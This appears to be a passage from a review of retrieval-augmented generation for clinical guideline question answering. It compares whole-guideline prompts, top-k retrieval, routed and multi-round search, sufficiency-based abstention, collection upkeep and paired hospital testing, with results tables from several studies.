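A citation lets a clinician check the text a model used, but it doesn't show whether the search missed a relevant recommendation. Developers can supply more text to make omissions less likely, or less text to reduce noise. They can also skip retrieval for some questions, search in several rounds, or have the system decline to answer. Each choice takes more time, risks missing evidence or requires more upkeep.

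### Three recommendations, five or the whole guideline

Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues, in *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, compared top-k retrieval with whole-guideline prompting on a Canadian guideline for children with concussion. Each recommendation in the guideline has its own identifier, so a program can check which ones an answer cites or misses. GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions with the entire guideline in its prompt, then with only the three or five recommendations that a combined keyword and embedding search ranked highest. The instructions and the low reasoning setting stayed the same.

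| Text in the prompt | Needed recommendations cited (recall) | Cited recommendations that were needed (precision) | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole guideline | 100% | 100% | 45 seconds |
| Top 3 | 36.0% | 100% | 25 seconds |
| Top 5 | 47.3% | 78.9% | 25 seconds |

In all three conditions, the model cited only recommendations that exist. With retrieval, however, it missed more than half of the recommendations it needed. If a question about returning to school and sport needs eight recommendations and the search supplies three, the model cannot cite the other five. Issaoui and colleagues call this the selection bottleneck. Putting the whole guideline in the prompt removes this bottleneck, though the model can still overlook a recommendation.

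The scores suggest that k was too small for these questions. If the model cited everything it received, it cited three correct recommendations with k = 3 and about 3.9 (5 × 0.789) with k = 5. Dividing each number by the corresponding recall (0.36 and 0.473) gives about 8.3 in both cases. So a typical question seems to have needed about eight recommendations, and even a perfect search could have supplied at most about 60% of them with k = 5. Issaoui and colleagues did not test a larger k.

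The perfect score for supplying the whole guideline is less convincing. The team built its list of the recommendations each question needed from an answer that an earlier version of its chatbot had given, removing those a clinician had marked as not applicable and adding those the clinician had listed as missing. Only one clinician reviewed each question. Two experts would rarely agree exactly on 52 such lists, so a perfect match suggests that the lists partly reflect how the chatbot already answered. Issaoui and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

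The extra 20 seconds may matter in an emergency department but hardly at all to someone writing a care plan. The delay also depends on the hosting service. Vach and colleagues suggest that prompt caching, which lets a service reuse its processing of a text that many questions share, could make retrieval unnecessary for a small number of documents. With a national library, a person or program would still have to choose the guideline, because an average NICE guideline fits easily into a current model's prompt but 300 of them contain about 2.9 million words.

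### The right guideline against a web search

When a clinician knows which guideline applies, supplying its full text can work much better than only naming it. For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 patient descriptions for which American and non-American guidelines recommend different brain or spine imaging. When the prompt named no guideline, GPT-o3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 each followed the American one in 27 of the 30 cases. Writing the prompts in French barely changed this. The table shows how often the models followed a non-American guideline when the prompt named it.

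| Model | Guideline named only | Named, with web search | Named, with the full PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Large | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |

The full PDF worked best for all three models. Web search had to find the right document first, and it helped the models by very different amounts. The team ran the first condition through APIs and the other two on the companies' public websites, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The sample is also small, with each of the 30 cases worth 3.3 points. The PDF produced gains of 50 points or more, which are too large for either problem to explain.

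MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, followed a named non-American guideline in only one of 30 cases in English. It could not accept PDF files, so the study does not show whether the full text would have helped it.

### What a full document costs a smaller model

A long document also contains recommendations for other patients. In the earlier comparison by Bergamaschi and colleagues, which covered seven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with one section of a BMJ monograph than with all of it. Supplying the whole monograph hurt the smaller Flash Lite models more. The table gives adherence for four of the seven models.

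| Model | No guidance | Up to five monographs chosen by the model | Correct monograph | Relevant section only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 71.6% | 73.2% | 77.5% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.1% | 79.2% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8% | 82.1% | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 88.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |

The weakest model gained 14.5 points when given the right section but only 5.9 when given the whole monograph containing it. The strongest model gained 13.0 and 9.3 points, respectively. When the weakest model had to choose the monographs itself, it gained only 1.6 points, losing most of the benefit it got from the right section.

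In one case, a patient had back pain with weakness in one foot and a reduced ankle reflex, which call for an immediate MRI scan. When given only the relevant section, Gemini 3.8 Flash usually ordered the scan. When given the full monograph, it usually postponed or declined the scan because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks.

Using sections takes extra work too. The team had a language model split every monograph into structured sections and check them against the source. The section-only condition also assumes the system knows which section the question concerns, which a live system would have to work out.

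Long prompts may also make models less likely to say that a fact is missing. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) tested this on patient records instead of guidelines, with 1,500 questions about facts the records did not contain. All four models declined to answer more often when they had only the notes from the last visit than when they had the full record, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Claude Haiku, for example, declined 99.4% of the time with the last visit's notes and 90.7% with the full record.

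A compromise is to let the number of passages vary. For NICE guidelines, Ive and colleagues ranked the sections by similarity to the question and added them in order, up to 95% of the total similarity. This cut the input from about 5,000 words to about 835. A broad question can then bring in more sections than a narrow one, but a needed section that ranks low is still left out.

### Retrieving for only some questions

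A router decides, before any search, whether a question needs retrieval. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (Chen, Cui and Cao, 2026) describes Oph-Guid-RAG, an eye care assistant that combines a router with a filter.

Its collection holds 305 guidelines, stored as 7,001 page images, so no parsing step can scramble a table or lose a flowchart's arrows. Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues (2025), in *FHIR-RAG-MEDS*, note that cutting text into passages can also break a table apart, which whole pages avoid. ColQwen2.5, an embedding model that accepts images, converts each page and query into vectors, and the answering model receives the page as an image with its layout intact. However, a page may contain several unrelated recommendations, and a recommendation that runs over a page break is split between two images.

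A question goes through these steps:

1. A planner splits it into at most three subquestions.
2. The router sends each subquestion either to the search or straight to the model. The search is meant for drug regimens, thresholds, contraindications, follow-up intervals and similar details.
3. For the search, the system rewrites the subquestion in the terms that guidelines use and finds the closest pages.
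4. GPT-5.2 checks each page against the question and discards irrelevant ones.
5. If no good page remains, the model answers that subquestion from memory.
6. The system merges the partial answers and attaches the pages it used.

In Chen and colleagues' example, the planner produced three subquestions about a complicated prescription. The filter rejected every page for two of them, so a guideline supported only one third of the answer. A reader who sees a guideline page attached to the merged answer could easily assume that the page supports all of it.

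The evaluation used 78 prompts from HealthBench, including 16 from its hard subset. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answered the same prompts without retrieval. The maximum score is 1.

| Prompts and measure | Oph-Guid-RAG | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 78, overall | 0.552 | 0.556 | 0.586 |
| All 78, completeness | 0.461 | 0.501 | 0.531 |
| Hard 16, overall | 0.386 | 0.297 | 0.376 |
| Hard 16, accuracy | 0.658 | 0.596 | 0.529 |
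| Hard 16, completeness | 0.048 | 0.097 | 0.114 |

Across all prompts, Oph-Guid-RAG was level with GPT-5.2 and below GPT-5.4. Its advantage came entirely from the hard prompts. If the overall score is a simple average over prompts, the other 62 must have averaged about 0.60 with Oph-Guid-RAG and 0.62 with GPT-5.2, so retrieval slightly lowered scores on easier questions even with a router and a filter.

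The gain on the hard prompts was 0.089 points, equivalent to about one and a half of the 16 prompts going from zero to a perfect score, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. The team picked the prompts by searching for words such as "eye" and "vision". If the program matched parts of words, it would have included any prompt containing "supervision", even one unrelated to ophthalmology.

Chen and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without the router, every subquestion went to the search, and accuracy on the hard prompts fell from 0.658 to 0.484. Without reranking, the overall score on those prompts fell to 0.282, below GPT-5.2 without any retrieval. Without query rewriting, completeness on those prompts rose from 0.048 to 0.160, while accuracy fell. These results come from the same 16 prompts, but their direction is consistent with the larger study by Kim and colleagues,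 whose filter discarded some useful passages along with the noise.

With all these controls, one question can take ten or more calls to a language model. The router can also be wrong, and the model then answers from memory when it needed the guideline. Sorting questions by the kind of information needed, as Oph-Guid-RAG does, is probably safer than relying on similarity scores, which failed as a signal in MAM-AI. A hospital could send every question about doses, thresholds or its own policies to the search.

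### Searching in several rounds

An agent can read the first search results, decide what is missing and search again. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, tested this with 25 models on 104 multiple-choice radiology questions. For each answer option, a research module searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and refined its queries when necessary. The system then compiled the evidence for and against every option into a report, which the tested model read before choosing an answer.

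Accuracy averaged 67% without retrieval, 69% with a single search and 75% with the report. The next table uses the researchers' size groups and is calculated from the number of questions each model got right.

| Group | No retrieval | Single search | Several rounds | Gain over no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) | 52.5% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 11.4 points |
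| Seven mid-sized models | 70.6% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 7.4 points |
| Six very large models | 80.4% | 80.4% | 83.5% | 3.0 points |

Larger models gain less. Among the very large models, DeepSeek-V3 went from 79 to 89 correct answers and GPT-5 from 85 to 92, while DeepSeek-R1 lost two. None of these changes was statistically significant on its own. The researchers describe the changes in very large models as under 2%, which is not true of every model.

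Mistral Large picked out the key concepts in each question and GPT-4o-mini wrote the report, so the experiment shows that small models can use a well-organised report from larger ones, not that they can do the research themselves. The test was also easier than an open question because the answer options guided the search. A board-certified radiologist improved from 51% to 68% with the same reports, so they did contain useful evidence.

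The average time per question rose from 54 seconds to 324 seconds. Most of the models ran on the researchers' own servers, and a faster service would shorten both times, but a six-fold increase is hard to accept at the bedside. *RASER* (2026) proposes a router that uses several rounds only for questions that seem to need them.

*RASER* also offers an explanation for the difference between small and large models, based on general-knowledge questions. The researchers replaced the correct answer in the retrieved passages with a plausible wrong one. Larger models more often gave the original answer, which they must have remembered, while smaller ones more often followed the text. Both better retrieval and bad passages therefore affect small models more. *MedAI* (2025) similarly found that two models with 4 billion parameters did well on questions about drug treatment when they had retrieved information.

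### Deciding that the passages are not enough

A filter checks passages one at a time, but a set of relevant passages can still be incomplete. For example, the search may find only two of the three warning signs for magnesium sulfate.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, judge the passages together. They call a context sufficient if someone could use it to construct a plausible, definitive answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example but not the answers to the questions, judged sufficiency correctly in 93% of 115 test cases.

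The team then sorted general-knowledge questions by whether the context was sufficient. Large models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered well with sufficient context, but without it they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models, Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often made errors or declined even with sufficient context. The better models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, so declining every such question would lose many correct answers. Using both the sufficiency judgement and the model's own confidence to decide when to answer raised the share of correct answers among answered questions by 2 to 10%.

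Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context has a serious gap when applied to guidelines. They deliberately count a context as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, so a check based on their definition could let through a passage from a superseded edition.

Instructing the model to decline to answer has the same weakness. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with good, degraded, missing or misleading passages. The misleading passages contained a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one. The instruction worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A passage with an altered dose may look correct to a model that does not already know the dose.

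Models also too often answer questions that a clinician would not. In a small test in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators judged that a clinician would defer or ask for more information on 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The model declined five of those 38, and two others that a clinician could have answered. Retrieval may not change this much. *CRISS* (2026), on a chatbot for staff who code cancer records, reports that locally run models with retrieval declined or hedged in 15.3% of answers, compared with 15.2% for a group of models without it. Proprietary models with retrieval did so in 23.1%, which may reflect how their developers trained them.

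Many clinical questions need a partial refusal. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that most tests score one answer per question, although the documents may cover only part of it. If the retrieved NICE passage recommends a drug but gives no dose, a good answer names the drug and says that the dose is not in the passage.

When the search fails, a system can answer from memory, as Oph-Guid-RAG does, or decline. Answering from memory is better when the question concerns common knowledge and the model is strong. But the model can only guess at a hospital's own policy, so it may invent a protocol. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) lists cases in which a system should decline, including questions about missing site policies and those that apply pregnancy protocols to adults who are not pregnant. Such questions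 closely resemble ones the system can answer. A system can also decline too often. The HIV assistant described earlier lost marks because it kept reporting that its excerpts lacked the answer, even to basic questions.

### Keeping the collection fit to search

Removing a withdrawn edition is the simplest way to cut the most harmful noise. Two editions of a guideline share nearly all their words, so an embedding search gives them nearly equal scores and cannot identify the current one. Bergamaschi and colleagues give the example of a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension and a 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 8.4%. The older American guidance started drug treatment at a risk of 10%, so it would have recommended only changes to his diet and habits. The 2025 guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he should also receive a drug.

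If staff delete the old edition without adding the new one, the search finds nothing, and a model that falls back on its training may well reproduce the old threshold. Staff also have to keep the old text in an archive, outside the search, so that they can investigate past answers.

Two current guidelines can also disagree. American guidance recommends a statin for an otherwise low-risk woman of 46 with type 2 diabetes, but NICE's does not, because her calculated risk is 4.5%, below its 10% threshold for routinely offering one. If both passages reach the prompt, the model may favour the American one. A hospital can avoid this by labelling each document with its country, date and status and restricting the search to those that apply locally. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, which compares guidelines on penile cancer, warns that guidelines from different bodies may differ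 because one was updated later than the other.

Clinicians can also settle conflicts before indexing. Kabak and colleagues searched a consolidated guideline a clinical group had assembled from several sources for older patients with multiple illnesses. In projects that turned such guidelines into conventional decision support, analysing the guidelines and consulting stakeholders often took three to six months, so this is slow to repeat with every revision.

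*Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* proposes a procedure for revisions. Staff watch for new guidelines, trials and safety notices, and appraise each one. Promising evidence is held separately from the active recommendations until a group of clinicians, pharmacists and other specialists approves or rejects it. Each change is recorded with its source, date and reason, and a way to undo it. The paper did not measure the procedure's effect on patients.

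Some passages should never enter the collection, even from a current guideline. Reference lists, tables of contents, practice questions and tables scrambled by parsing match a query's words as closely as a recommendation does, but give the model nothing to use. The student exercise in MAM-AI's collection took one of only three places in the prompt. Drafts and single trials are riskier because they can look like recommendations.

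### A test on the hospital's own questions

A hospital can use a paired test to find out whether retrieval will help its model, with its documents, on its staff's questions, which the published results can't show. It runs the same model on the same questions with and without retrieval, as Vollmer and colleagues did, and changes nothing else.

The test questions should come from what staff ask, not from the guidelines. They should include patient cases, questions on local policy, and some that the collection does not answer. Before anyone sees an answer, clinicians write down the must-have statements for each question, or the correct response if no document covers it. They then count the must-have statements covered, the invented or outdated recommendations, and the wrong refusals. A checklist is harder to bias than an overall impression of quality, which matters because the surgeons in the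 oral cancer study could nearly always tell which answers came from a model with the guideline.

The system should also save the passages it retrieved. If the right passage is missing, the search needs improving. If the right passage was in the prompt and the answer is still wrong, the hospital can try a stronger model or a shorter extract. Where one guideline covers most of the questions, the hospital can easily add a third run with the guideline's full text in the prompt.

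For a simple right-or-wrong score, only the questions on which the two runs differ help measure retrieval's effect. Suppose that out of 100 questions, retrieval corrects 15 answers and spoils 5. If it had no real effect, each of those 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. For a split of 8 to 4, the figure is about 39%, so the hospital would need more questions before drawing a conclusion. Dangerous answers are rarer, so measuring them takes even larger samples. If none appear in 100 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

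The hospital has to repeat the test whenever the model changes, even in a routine upgrade by the supplier, because retrieval that helped the old model could add noise with the new one. In the ophthalmology study, GPT-5.4 without retrieval scored higher than Oph-Guid-RAG on the full set of prompts and nearly as high on the hard ones.

Changes to the collection are also a reason to repeat the test. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of AI in liver medicine, lists version control and performance after guideline updates among the things to evaluate before live use. Rerunning the original questions shows whether new documents have pushed out passages that the search used to find. Asking a few new questions about each revised recommendation, with and without the guideline, shows whether the model gives the current advice and whether it needs the guideline to do so.
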